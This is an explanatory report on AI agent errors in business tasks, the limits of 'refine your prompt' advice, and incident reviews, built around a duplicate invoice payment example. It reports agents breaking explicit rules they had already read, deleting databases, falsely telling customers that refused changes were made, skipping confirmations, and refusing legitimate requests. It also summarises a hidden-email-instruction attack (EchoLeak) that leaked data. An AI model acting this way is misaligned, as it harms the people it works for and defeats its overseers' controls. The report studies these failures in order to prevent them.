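Prompt fixes work best when the instructions caused the error. Many coding agents read an instruction file at the start of every session, and programmers often forget to update it. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small software projects in which the file asked for one convention and all the existing code used another. They tested Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, and OpenAI's Codex CLI, running GPT-6 Sol. The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1 percent of their choices and the existing code in 4.2 percent.

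Xu and Wu then added one sentence to the user's instructions, telling the agents to follow the code when it disagreed with the documentation. After this change, the agents followed the code in 91.4 percent of their choices. Without that sentence, Claude Code had pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but had mostly followed the documentation anyway, so it needed a rule about which source to follow.

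Moving a rule can help as well. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 open models (models that anyone can download) on 97 workplace tasks that an agent could finish only by breaking a rule. In one kind of task, a payment needs two signatures and the payment tool shows that one is missing. The agents broke the rule in 32.2 percent of runs when it was in a company document and in 4.7 percent when the user stated it in the request. Six models broke document rules in at least half of their runs and the other six in about 6 percent or less, so the choice of model mattered at least as much as where the rule appeared.

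### Clear rules that agents break

Replit's and PocketOS's agents had clear rules and broke them, and Lee and colleagues found the same behavior in their tests. When they repeated the tasks, told the agent to finish the work, and sent it back when it stopped early, violations rose to 8.5 percent for rules in the user's request and 43.6 percent for rules in documents. In nearly all of the document violations in these runs, the agent had already opened the passage containing the rule. In 87 of 98 sampled violations, it had written the rule down before breaking it.

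An operator whose prompt ends with "process every invoice today" might therefore prevent more errors by deleting that line than by adding another rule.

Agents seem to be worst at following rules that require them to stop, such as "Hold any possible duplicate and ask the operator." *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four coding agents on rules about AI-written contributions to software projects. The agents sometimes followed rules that added a step, such as disclosing AI use, but never followed rules that required them to refuse the task or hand it to a person. Quoting the ban word for word raised refusals to 10 percent for GPT-5.5 and left the other three agents at zero.

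Prompts do better in other tests. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) wrote requests meant to make an agent break a company's policy, for example by transferring more than the limit. Claude Sonnet 5 broke the policy in 98.5 percent of these cases without being given the policy, and in 14.8 percent with the policy in its prompt. With the policy, it also refused 8.8 percent of legitimate requests.

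Exceptions may weaken a rule. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), agents took an unsafe action in 12.9 percent of trials despite an explicit prohibition, but most of those cases involved one rule, a ban on deleting backups that made an exception for written approval. Agents broke that rule in 46.1 percent of trials and the other rules in 4.6 percent. The exception may not be the only reason for the difference, because the text that prompted agents to delete the backups also included a claim that it took precedence.

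Pressure from customers can also affect whether an agent errs. According to *Concordat* (2026), an agent running on Haiku, Anthropic's small model, skipped a required confirmation in 29 of 128 runs with pushy customers and never with cooperative ones.

These percentages come from cases the researchers designed to tempt the agents, so they are not everyday error rates. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) likewise tests agents on 41 ordinary-looking business requests, each containing a trap. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon were among the four best of 19 models, but each still made a false claim, leaked data or committed some other violation in 22 to 24 percent of runs. Most invoices contain no trap, so an agent that fails one hard case in five could still process 99.8 percent of a month's invoices correctly.

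### Facts the agent does not have

*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) includes a case in which an employee asks an agent to share the onboarding folder with a new engineer. One file in the folder, "Team Reference Sheet", contains pay guidance that only managers and human resources staff may see. Nothing the agent can read identifies the file as restricted, so it shares the whole folder. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, broke company policy in 54 to 59 of 60 such cases. Even if the prompt said "Never share restricted files", the agent couldn't tell which files were restricted. Wu and Gong also built a checking program that had the missing information about files and people, and it classified 93 percent of the agents' actions correctly.

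Sometimes the agent has the correct information but relies on a false claim instead. Sadon and colleagues planted chat messages claiming that a customer's support ticket had been reopened, although the ticket system showed it as solved. The 19 models reported the ticket as open in 47 of 57 runs. A better prompt could help here, because the operator can state which record to trust, much as Xu and Wu did.

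### Rewording and standing instructions

Operators often respond to a broken rule by rewording it. Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, tested how much rewording matters by writing one rule in four ways and adding each version to the instruction files for 86 programming tasks. The rule required a short comment in every function the agent added or changed. The table shows how often Claude Code followed it completely.

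| Wording | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Add the comment to every function you add or change | 78% | 72% |
| The same, with a reason | 77% | 49% |
| If you add or change a function, add the comment | 64% | 36% |
| Never add or change a function without the comment | 71% | 17% |

With Sonnet 5, rewording the rule changed the result by 54 points. "Never" worked worst, though many people would use it in a rule about duplicate payments. With Opus 5, rewording changed the result by only 14 points. On another coding agent running an open model, giving a reason worked better than a plain command, though the agent rarely followed either. The study tested only one sentence per style, so the advice to avoid "never" may not apply to other rules. But it does show that a company can lose the benefit of a carefully worded prompt when it switches models.

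*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,053 instructions from real projects with code that agents later contributed. On average, agents followed an instruction 59.8 percent of the time. They always followed 54.4 percent of the instructions and never followed 37.3 percent. This split is rough, because about a quarter of the instructions applied to only one contribution and the scripts that checked compliance were sometimes wrong. Still, an operator who sees an agent ignore an instruction once has some reason to expect it to happen again.

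Instruction files seem to change how agents work more than whether they succeed. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) found that agents used a particular software tool 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. Files written by a project's developers raised the success rate by 2.4 percent on average, which could be chance, and increased costs by up to 19 percent. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) found no measurable effect on correctness in 288 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, though a study of that size could miss a modest one. Khatri examined the near misses and concluded that the agents had lacked skill, not information about the project. By analogy, telling the invoice agent to search the ledger will probably make it search more, but may not make it better at recognizing a duplicate.

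New instructions can also cause new errors. In Dhuri's study, the rules file contained two rules that conflicted on the test tasks. Three agents were barely affected, but Codex CLI's score on hidden tests fell from 99.0 to 67.7 percent.

### How many clean runs show that the fix worked?

If an agent runs 5,000 tasks a month and makes an error in 0.2 percent of them, it makes 10 errors a month. A new prompt that cuts the rate to 0.05 percent would leave 2.5 errors a month, or 30 a year.

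After changing the prompt, the operator will probably rerun a task to see whether it goes well. The old prompt would pass this test 99.8 percent of the time and the new one 99.95 percent, so one clean run gives almost no evidence about which is better. One success can mislead on hard tasks too. In *BizAgentBench* (2026), GPT-6 Sol completed 61.3 percent of business tasks correctly, but 40.0 percent when it had to succeed three times.

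If an agent's error rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 0.05 percent, the operator needs about 6,000 clean runs in a row, because 0.9995ⁿ has to be 0.05 or less. That is more than a month of work. A prompt with a true error rate of exactly 0.05 percent would average about three errors in those runs and pass the test only one time in 20. The prompt would have to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing.

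Replaying the logged situation is much more efficient. The operator gives the agent the same two invoices, the same prompt and a copy of the ledger as it was that day, with the real payment system disconnected. Suppose the old prompt fails in 30 percent of these replays. If the new prompt were no better, the chance of 20 clean replays in a row would be 0.7²⁰, or about 1 in 1,250. Twenty clean replays would therefore be strong evidence of an improvement, but the new prompt could still fail up to 14 percent of the time in that situation.

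| What the operator wants to show, with 95 percent confidence | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| The error rate on ordinary tasks is below the old 0.2% | About 1,500 |
| The error rate on ordinary tasks is below 0.05% | About 6,000 |
| The logged situation fails less than 30% of the time | 9 |
| The logged situation fails less than 7.5% of the time | 39 |

The last row corresponds to the monthly target. If all 10 monthly errors come from situations like the logged one, where the agent fails 30 percent of the time, it must encounter about 33 such situations a month. Cutting the failure rate to 7.5 percent would leave 2.5 errors. So 39 replays without an error could provide evidence that would otherwise take 6,000 ordinary runs, but only if the other errors resemble the logged one. The replays would not test how the agent handles a duplicate in another currency.

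The operator also has to replay the old prompt first. If it fails only once in 100 replays, it would pass 20 in a row 82 percent of the time, so 20 clean replays of the new prompt would be little evidence of a fix. Checking how the agent reached the right result is also worthwhile. In one set of *Concordat* runs, 8 of the 13 tasks in which the agent skipped the confirmation still got full marks because the final records were correct. An invoice agent that holds the duplicate without searching the ledger may have been right only by luck.

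### What blocking costs

After Alexey Grigorev lost his course database, he added backups, daily restore tests and protection against deletion. None of his preventive measures involved changing the agent, according to *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026). Such measures interfere little with ordinary work because people rarely need to delete a live database. Blocking payments would disrupt work more, since a company pays invoices all day.

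If the agent could prepare payments but not release them, a person would have to approve all 5,000 a month. At two minutes each, that would take 167 hours, roughly one full-time job. The company could instead hold only payments that repeat an earlier amount to the same supplier. Suppose the agent's 10 monthly errors are all such duplicates, and the company also makes 190 legitimate repeat payments, such as rent and subscriptions. A person would spend nearly seven hours a month reviewing the 200 held payments, and only one in 20 would be a duplicate. Comparing invoice dates as well would let most rent payments through, but it would miss a duplicate that the supplier had sent with a new date.

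One of Reddy and colleagues' gates was about as imprecise, with only 5 percent of its rejections correct, while another was right all 161 times it rejected a command. Together, their four gates raised GPT-5.2's success rate on airline tasks from 61.2 to 71.6 percent, because the agent could try something else after a rejection.

The results are worse where legitimate and forbidden actions look alike. *LEANGUARD* (2026) reports that its gates lowered success on retail tasks by 7.9 points and raised it by about 2.5 points on airline and telecom tasks. In *NOMOS* (2026), gates made an airline agent more consistent but lowered scores by up to 76 points on tasks where legitimate work had the same form as an attack. A supplier's duplicate invoice and its regular monthly invoice may look just as similar.

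Switching to a better model might also prevent errors without any change to the prompt. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive or unauthorized actions. Like a prompt fix, though, an upgrade changes only the odds of an error, and the operator would have to repeat the replays on the new model.

The more an agent's error could cost, the more effort a company should put into blocking it. If the errors are awkward emails, 30 a year may be acceptable and a better prompt is enough. If one error can cost $48,000, seven hours of checking a month is worthwhile, and the company can also improve the prompt so that fewer errors reach the gate.

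The gate's builder also needs to decide who learns about a rejection. Sadon and colleagues blocked every change their agents attempted and usually told the agents so, yet the most common violation was a false claim about an action or a record. Typically, an agent told a customer or colleague that it had made a change the system had refused. An invoice agent might likewise tell a supplier that a payment is on the way when it is still waiting for approval.

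## Does "refine your prompt" weaken accountability and learning?

An operator who rewords a prompt after an error is treating the old wording as the cause, which is sometimes right. But when the cause was something else, such as an incomplete ledger, the new wording may stop anyone from looking further, so the manager never has to explain the 50,000-dollar limit and the vendor never hears about the problem.

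In *Stop blaming the prompt for your agent bugs*, Iqbal describes an agent that matched 412 invoices and logged no errors, yet the finance staff redid the whole batch by hand the next morning. Iqbal writes that the usual response is to reword the prompt, which works in a test that afternoon and fails the following Tuesday.

### Who tells users to refine their prompts

Much of the advice to refine prompts comes from guides to AI writing assistants. Microsoft's *Iterate on Copilot output to get better results* tells users to improve a draft through small changes to the prompt or the draft itself, and says that needing to do so is "not a sign that Copilot failed". Replit's *Effective prompting* lists four ways to change the prompt if a result isn't right: add detail, give an example, simplify the instruction or explain it differently. But after Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database,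 the company changed its product by separating live databases from test ones.

Universities pass on similar advice. Texas State University suggests that Copilot users "refine your question and ask again" if they don't succeed. The University of Oregon's *Prompting Copilot* recommends an agent called Prompt Coach and reminds users that they remain responsible for reviewing the output.

"Refine your prompt" is good advice for a draft email, because the user sees the draft before anyone acts on it and another attempt takes a minute. Microsoft also advises starting over when a response misses the goal entirely. But when an agent makes payments, the operator may see the result only after the money has gone.

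Some writers blame the user more directly. The company Kascade's blog post *It's not Copilot's fault, your prompt sucks* compares a vague prompt to saying "Surprise me!" in a restaurant. On Replit's forum, a user argued in *Garbage in, garbage out. Sometimes, it's our fault, not the AI* that many failures come from people instructing the agent badly. In a post that karashiiro quotes, Andrej Karpathy, a former AI researcher at OpenAI and Tesla, wrote that failing to get the gains AI now offers "feels decidedly like skill issue". He made a similar remark about agents on a podcast, according to gentic.news' *Andrej Karpathy*.

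Karpathy's idea of skill goes beyond writing prompts to include mastering memory, permissions and tools. *Slop is a Skill Issue*, an engineer's talk about poor AI-written code, is also about the engineering around agents. In both cases the fault stays with the people using AI, but they could respond by changing the system as easily as by fixing the prompt.

### What support staff tell users whose rules fail

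Users on the support forum for Cursor, the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's data, complain that agents ignore their rules. In *Rules in settings are often ignored* (2026), a user had told the agent to explain things in chat and not write documentation, but it wrote a document. The user asked Cursor to enforce rules more strictly or make the limits of those rules clear.

Someone replying for the team called the problem a "known limitation" and suggested phrasing the rule positively, with a reason, though the suggested version still included a sentence beginning with "Never". The best phrasing can depend on the model, as the wording tests described earlier found. The forum closed the thread automatically 22 days after the last reply.

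Other replies are similar. In *Cursor ignoring .cursorrules*, the respondent confirmed that the rules had reached the model, called the failure "model behavior, not a bug in how the rules are delivered", and then pointed to an ambiguous phrase in the user's rule. In *The agent is ignoring the Rules*, a respondent called such failures "normal behavior" because models are probabilistic.

These replies admit that models ignore rules, so they don't put all the blame on the user. But they leave the user to work around a weakness that only the vendor or the model's developer can reduce. Some support advice goes further. In *OMG these agents are like children running with scissors*, the user learned how to write a tighter plan, require approval for unlisted commands, and turn on protection against deleting files. These threads show that support staff give such advice, but not how often, because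 people mostly post when something has gone wrong.

### How people judge the user

Ordinary people sometimes fault the user too. For *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, Banks (2025) interviewed 28 people who were not AI experts and showed them seven invented conversations in which an AI behaved badly. The AI insulted someone who had asked for encouragement in one, blocked a worker's access to leisure activities for 48 hours in another, and recommended a hotel inside a volcano in a third.

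In all seven cases, some participants faulted the human as well as the AI. They asked why the person hadn't walked away, switched to another AI or understood what the tool could do. Participants who knew more about AI often blamed poor prompting. One said the person "did not give clear parameters". Others blamed the programmers. In the vacation case, some also held the vague prompt against the AI, criticizing it for not following up on the request.

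Banks doesn't report how many participants blamed the prompt, and one researcher analyzed all the interviews. Only a few of the conversations resembled work, and none involved an employee who had to answer to an employer for a loss. The study shows that some people blame their prompts without a vendor encouraging them to, but it doesn't show that this changes what they do next.

People answer differently when asked who should deal with AI's harms in general. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, surveyed 960 Americans, who could name several parties. About 49 percent named governments and regulators, 47 percent named AI companies, and only 12 percent named users. But this question was about prevention, and the same people might still criticize a colleague for a careless prompt.

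When asked what could go wrong in a particular situation, 27 percent of participants described made-up information and 28 percent described other poor output, but few mentioned choices that companies make when they build or release a system. An operator likewise sees the prompt and the payment, but not how the vendor trained the model. Li and colleagues warn against giving users "responsibility without power".

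### Does the operator end up with the fault?

Critics could argue that when operators are told to refine their prompts, they take the fault, and nobody questions whoever chose the tool, the permissions or the number of payments to review. The operators then correct their prompts privately, so the vendor gets no report and another team has the same failure. Each of these steps is plausible, but some have stronger evidence than others.

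The evidence is mixed on whether the operator gets the blame. IBM's survey of employees and the experiments about the hospital nurse suggest that the operator does, but in the experiments about hacked bank accounts, the AI got more blame than a user who had asked only for money. *Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?* (Bramwell, 2026) describes a Wharton study in which managers said it was unclear who should be responsible.

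None of these researchers compared people who had heard "refine your prompt" with people who had not, so the advice itself may not increase the operator's share of the blame.

Some commentators worry about the opposite excuse, that the AI acted on its own. *Don't Blame the Bot* (Trent, 2026) argues that if a deployed system did something, a human created the conditions for it. The Irish Times' *Humans must always be responsible for AI* (2026) similarly argues that people set the parameters within which agents act and must set them correctly. Neither argument singles out the operator. In the invoice case, the manager set the most important parameter, the payment limit, so a company that blamed the operator instead of the AI could still be blaming the wrong person.

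### Does the lesson stay private?

Whether anyone records a prompt fix depends on where the prompt is stored. An operator who edits personal settings may leave no record for colleagues. Programmers often keep instructions in a file alongside their code, where version-control software can show who changed what and when. Fixes are therefore more likely to go unrecorded in an accounts-payable department than in a software team, but there seem to be no figures for either.

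Vendors do get some reports. In *Agent repeatedly ignores user rules and makes changes beyond explicit scope*, the person replying for Cursor suggested shorter instructions, but also asked for examples and an identifier that would let engineers find the logs. It is a reasonable guess that other users blame their own wording and never write in, but vendors cannot easily count them.

Even a vendor that receives reports may struggle to aggregate them. *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026) points out that there is no agreed measure of the gap between what a user asked for and what the AI did, and proposes one. Without an agreed measure, a vendor can attribute almost any failure to an unclear request.

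The same complaint does recur. The user in *Cursor ignoring .cursorrules* pointed to older, closed threads about the same problem with several models. That doesn't prove nobody learned from the earlier cases. Cursor's team knew about the problem, which may have persisted because nobody knows how to make a model follow every rule. Another user's private prompt would not have changed that.

### Weak and strong remedies in hospitals

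Patient-safety researchers have studied in more detail how organizations choose remedies after human errors. Investigators often use a scale, developed at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, that grades a remedy by how much it relies on people remembering and trying harder. The hospital examples in the table come from studies that used such grades, and the last column applies the grades to the agent.

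| Strength | In a hospital | After the agent pays twice |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Retrain staff, discuss the incident at a meeting | Teach the operator to write better prompts, remind the reviewer to look carefully |
| Medium | Revise a policy or guideline | Rewrite the agent's standing instructions |
| Strong | Standardize equipment, simplify a process | Have the payment software hold any second payment of the same amount to the same supplier |

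*Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* graded 1,006 recommendations from 300 investigations, giving 1,314 grades because some recommendations combined several remedies. Of the grades, 51 percent were medium, 43 percent weak and 6 percent strong. Only 61 investigations included a strong recommendation, while 30 proposed only weak ones and 42 made no recommendations.

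Other reviews had similar findings. *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation*, a review of earlier studies, found that fewer than 7 percent of recommendations were strong. It suggests that the focus on individuals both reflects and reinforces a weak just culture. Most of the improvements examined in *Improvement proposals and actions in medication error reports* were weak or vague, or lacked a specific action.

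*Our first review*, a study of public hospitals in Hong Kong, shows that a weak remedy can leave the cause of an error unexplained. After a patient received the wrong dose of gentamicin, an antibiotic, investigators listed unclear communication among a nurse, a dispenser and a pharmacist as one cause. They recommended sharing the incident at a training forum and a nurses' meeting, but didn't say what had been unclear. The reviewers wanted to know how and why the communication had broken down. Similarly, blaming an unclear prompt explains little unless someone identifies the unclear sentence and explains how it led to the payment.

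The comparison is limited because a prompt fix reaches the agent on every later task, while a nurse may forget a training session. Rewording a prompt is therefore probably better than reminding staff. The grades also reflect how well experts expect a remedy to work, and these studies did not measure whether the same errors recurred.

The studies also don't show that blame leads investigators to choose weak remedies. An investigator may recommend training because new equipment costs too much or needs someone else's approval. Similarly, an operator may reword the prompt because it is the only part of the system they are allowed to change. In that case, better advice to operators would achieve little, and the company would need to give someone the authority to change the payment software.

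### Blame and reporting

Research on human error gives some support to Allspaw's argument that blame keeps failures hidden. In the 1990s, the organizational researcher Amy Edmondson compared hospital nursing units and found that, contrary to her expectation, better-led units recorded more medication errors, apparently because nurses there were more willing to report them. The study covered only a few units and did not change how managers treated anyone, so it is suggestive at most.

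Danish air traffic controllers had been afraid of punishment and press coverage, and in 2001 a new law promised them confidentiality and protection from penalties. By the air traffic service's own account, reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The law also made reporting compulsory, so the protection can't explain the whole increase.

An operator who expects to be told "your prompt was bad" has less reason to report an agent's failure, just as a controller who expected punishment did. But criticism of a prompt is much milder than losing a license, so it may deter few people. The effect would probably be larger in a company that assesses prompting skill in performance reviews.

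### Correcting the payment or questioning the limit

In the 1970s, Chris Argyris, who studied how organizations learn, distinguished two responses to error. In single-loop learning, people correct an action but keep the rule behind it. In double-loop learning, they also question the rule. He compared single-loop learning to a thermostat that turns on the heat when a room falls below 68 degrees. Asking whether 68 is the right setting would be double-loop learning.

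In the invoice case, adding "never pay the same invoice twice" to the prompt is single-loop learning. Asking why an agent is allowed to release 50,000 dollars with only a nine-second review is double-loop learning. This distinction differs from the one between prompt fixes and system changes. A company could build software that blocks duplicates without ever asking whether the agent should make payments unsupervised. An operator rewriting a prompt might discover that the company has no agreed definition of a duplicate, and raise that with the manager.

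A prompt fix can also hide the fault it works around. Suppose the operator tells the agent to search old emails for payments that haven't reached the ledger. The duplicate payments may stop, but the ledger is still out of date, and the next clerk or agent to rely on it could make the same mistake. *CARE* (2026), a paper on customer-service agents, warns that a model can similarly learn to work around a broken tool during training.

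Argyris also noticed that capable professionals can be poor at this kind of learning. When management consultants discussed a project that had gone badly, they blamed unclear goals, the clients and their own managers. Similarly, when an AI agent errs, the operator may blame the agent and the manager may blame the prompt, without either examining their own decision.

Germani and Spitale (2026) argue in *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* that the idea of skilled prompters as "clever wizards" is false and potentially harmful, because it draws effort away from the subject knowledge people need to judge an output. For example, an accounts clerk who knows that suppliers often resend invoices under new numbers may be more useful than an expert prompter who doesn't. Germani and Spitale assign responsibility to developers, institutions and societies as well as users, according to the influence each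 has. Their argument is about ethics, and the paper contains no data on what companies do.

### When the prompt really is at fault

Some failures do come from poor instructions. In the tests of outdated instruction files, adding one sentence changed most of the agents' choices. Sending such a failure to the vendor would waste both companies' time, and never blaming the prompt would teach a company as little as always blaming it.

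Treating the result as the operator's own work may also improve checking, as the experiment with AI-employee labels suggested for some managers. An operator who feels responsible for the prompt and the payment may check the list more carefully than one who thinks the agent should have known better, provided there is time to do so.

A prompt can preserve a lesson better than coaching. If a manager coaches a clerk about duplicates, the lesson is lost when the clerk leaves. A rule in a shared file reaches every agent that reads it, and the next operator can see who added it and, if the author left a note, why. In *AI Agent Rules*, a discussion on a Django web framework forum, one developer described improving such a file over time. Another complained that each tool read its own file, which can scatter a team's lessons across files.

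Shared instructions also help agents in some tests. O'Reilly's *Agent skills work* reports that instructions selected and edited by people raised success by 16.2 percent on average across 84 tasks, while instructions written by models gave no consistent benefit. In a test by Vercel, a web-hosting company, described in The Decoder's *A simple text file beats complex skill systems for AI coding agents*, agents passed 53 percent of the time without documentation and 100 percent with a compressed guide in their instruction file. When the same kind of material came in packages that agents had to choose to open, they didn't open them in 56 percent of cases. The studies of project instruction files described earlier found little or no gain, so the benefit probably depends on whether a file gives the agent information it didn't already have.

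The objection that refining prompts weakens accountability and learning is strongest when one operator guesses at the cause of an error and edits a private prompt, and weakest when a team has found the cause, keeps the prompt in a shared file and explains the change there.

### An experiment that would test the advice

No published study appears to directly test whether telling people to refine their prompts changes whom they blame, what they report or whether the failure happens again. Banks's interviews come closest, but they record opinions about failures and do not compare ways of responding to them.

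Researchers could test this with people who supervise AI agents at work. Each participant would investigate a duplicate payment using the prompt, the log and the ledger. The researchers would vary the true cause: the prompt lacked a rule, the agent ignored a clear rule, or the ledger was missing a payment. They could confirm each cause as *CARE* recommends, by replaying the failure and changing the model, prompt and tools one at a time.

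Half the participants would first read "Refine your prompt and try again," and the other half would read "Find out what caused this." All would be able to edit the prompt, change the agent's permissions, write in a shared log and report to the vendor. If they could only edit the prompt, a preference for prompt fixes would show only that they had no alternative.

| Claim about the advice | What the researchers would measure |
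|---|---|
| The operator takes the fault | How participants divide 100 points among the operator, reviewer, manager, company and vendor |
| The lesson stays private | Whether they write a usable entry in the shared log |
| The vendor hears nothing | Whether they send a report that takes a few minutes to write |
| The failure returns | How often the agent pays a new duplicate for a second participant, who inherits the prompt, settings and log |

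If the advice to "refine your prompt" does harm, it probably does so mainly when the ledger is incomplete or the agent ignored a clear rule. When the prompt did lack a rule, people who read the advice might finish sooner and do just as well. A study of only that case could make the advice look harmless, and a study of only incomplete ledgers could make it look worse than it is.

The study would need to be fairly large. If 40 percent of participants report to the vendor after the neutral message and 30 percent after the advice, researchers would need about 355 people per message for an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent threshold. Detecting it separately for each of the three causes would take about 2,130 people in total.

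A company could run a simpler version by randomly assigning each department one of two incident forms. One form asks only how the department will improve the prompt, and the other also asks about permissions, tools and workload. After six months, the company could compare how often the same kind of failure recurred in each group. It should count repeats from payment records, because if the prompt-only form discourages reporting, the departments that use it will seem to have fewer failures.

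## How can a review find the cause and still hold someone responsible?

Operators who guess at the cause of an error tend to fix whatever they are allowed to change. An investigator works from records instead, and someone then has to decide who is responsible. Holding people responsible can make the cause harder to find, because people who expect punishment tell an investigator less.

### Where investigators look for causes

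Aviation investigators use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System to sort the causes of accidents into four levels. The lowest is the unsafe act, such as a pilot's mistake. The next three are the conditions that made the act more likely, failures of supervision, and the organization's processes. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) applied this idea of a chain of causes to AI agents in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*.

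Ezell and colleagues sort causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System factors stay the same from task to task and include the training data, the vendor's standing instructions and the scaffolding, the code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors vary with each use and include how someone worded the task, which tools the agent had and what information it could reach. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in the agent's behavior, and they use the term without assuming that an agent thinks like a person.

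Cognitive errors can occur in observation, understanding, decision-making or action. An invoice agent that overlooked the earlier payment in its search results failed at observation. If it saw the payment but took it for a different invoice, it failed at understanding. If it recognized the duplicate and paid anyway because the prompt said to clear the list, the failure was in the decision. If it tried to hold the payment but sent the wrong command, the failure was in the action.

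This scheme has no separate categories for supervision and the organization, the top two levels in aviation's. The 50,000-dollar limit is a contextual factor, because Ezell and colleagues include excessive access to tools in that category. A reviewer with nine seconds for each payment is harder to classify. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, recommends that insurers push for reports on all three kinds of factor, but adds that aviation investigators almost always also study the organizational decisions behind a technical failure.

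### Which records a deployer can get

To test these possible causes, an investigator needs logs of what the agent read and did, documentation of the system, and details of its tools. An ordinary business customer can get only some of these.

| Record | What it can settle in the invoice case | Can the company get it? |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt and the invoices the agent read | Whether the rule on duplicates covered a new reference number | Yes, if it kept the version in use that day |
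| Commands to tools and their results | Whether the agent searched the ledger and what it found | Usually, from the agent's log or the company's own software |
| The model's written reasoning | How the agent interpreted the second invoice | Often only a summary |
| Model version and settings | Whether a replay uses the same agent | Usually the version, less often the settings |
| Changes to the vendor's instructions and scaffolding | Whether an update came just before the error | Only if the vendor agrees |
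| Training data and methods | Why the model tends to make this error | Almost never |

Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep even the training records and share them with investigators on request. A vendor has little reason to do that for a customer who lost 48,000 dollars. The agent's written reasoning is also imperfect evidence, because it does not always match the process that produced the action.

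EchoLeak shows why reviews need these records. Researchers found that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant, reveal private data. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could tell that the scaffolding had not filtered out the instructions, but not whether the model had mistaken them for the user's request or had recognized them as malicious and complied anyway.

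Records can also expire. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some approved customers could arrange for it to keep none. The EU's AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Predictable Paths* that even this may be too short when an attacker compromises an agent gradually. An accounts-payable agent probably isn't a high-risk system under the Act. The company can avoid the problem by copying the logs to its own storage, where the agent cannot change them.

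The account the agent used also matters. If it logged in as the operator, the payment software would show that the operator had paid the supplier twice.

### A review of the duplicate payment

Suppose the company finds the second payment on March 18 and reconstructs this timeline.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 12 | The finance manager gives the agent its 50,000-dollar limit. Nobody tests it on duplicates. |
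| March 1 | The agent's copy of the ledger updates, as it does once a month. |
| March 2 | The agent pays the invoice that the supplier emailed. |
| March 9 | The supplier uploads the invoice to the portal, which gives it a new number. The agent searches its copy of the ledger for that number, finds nothing and prepares a second payment. The reviewer approves it along with 399 others. |
| March 16 | The supplier files for bankruptcy. |
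| March 18 | A clerk checking the bank statement notices the duplicate. The operator pauses the agent and saves its logs. |

If the vendor deletes logs after 30 days, the record of the second payment would have disappeared on April 8. Any log from the day the manager set the limit would already be gone.

The review finds several contributing factors. The ledger copy was out of date, the agent searched only by reference number, and the prompt didn't define a duplicate. The manager also set a high limit without testing, and the reviewer had too little time. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend recording both the autonomy an agent has by design and the autonomy it has in effect. In this case, the process required a person to approve every payment, but the agent was in effect making the decisions.

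The operator then replays the March 9 task 20 times under each of four conditions, with the payment system disconnected.

| Prompt | Ledger copy | Replays in which the agent paid again |
|---|---|---|
| Original | March 1 | 20 of 20 |
| Defines a duplicate by supplier, amount and date | March 1 | 20 of 20 |
| Original | Up to date | 17 of 20 |
| Defines a duplicate by supplier, amount and date | Up to date | 0 of 20 |

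The agent needed both the new prompt and the new ledger. An operator who tried only the prompt would have concluded that the wording didn't matter, and one who tried only the ledger would have concluded that the ledger barely mattered. Investigators who change one thing at a time should therefore also test the changes together. Since 20 clean replays don't rule out another failure, the company adds a check outside the model.

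| Action | Owner | Due | Evidence that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the vendor the log and ask why the agent searches only by number | Operator | March 25 | The vendor's written answer |
| Define a duplicate in the prompt | Operator | March 27 | The replays |
| Connect the agent to the live ledger | IT manager | April 3 | The replays |
| Hold any second payment of the same amount to the same supplier | Head of finance software | April 3 | Ten old duplicates, all held in a test |
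| Require approval only above 10,000 dollars, with two minutes for each payment | Finance manager | April 10 | Approval times in the payment software |
| Slip one known duplicate a month into the reviewer's list | Internal auditor | May 1 | The share that the reviewer catches |

A real review would give people's names as well as their job titles. The agent stays off until April 10, and the clerks pay the invoices until then. This is in line with *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), a paper on security incidents at three AI companies, which recommends that the responsible team approve a restart only after testing the correction.

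### What each party knew and controlled

The timeline shows what happened, but not who should have prevented it. To decide that, the company can ask what each party knew, what it controlled and what its job or contract required it to check.

| Party | Knew | Controlled | Had to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Suppliers sometimes resend invoices under new numbers | The prompt | That the instructions covered common cases |
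| Reviewer | What the payment list showed | Approval or rejection | Every payment |
| IT manager | The agent's ledger copy updated monthly | The update schedule | That the copy worked |
| Finance manager | The reviewer had one hour for 400 payments | The limit, the review time and the decision to use the agent | That payment controls worked |
| Vendor | The agent searched by reference number | The search tool | That the product matched its documentation |

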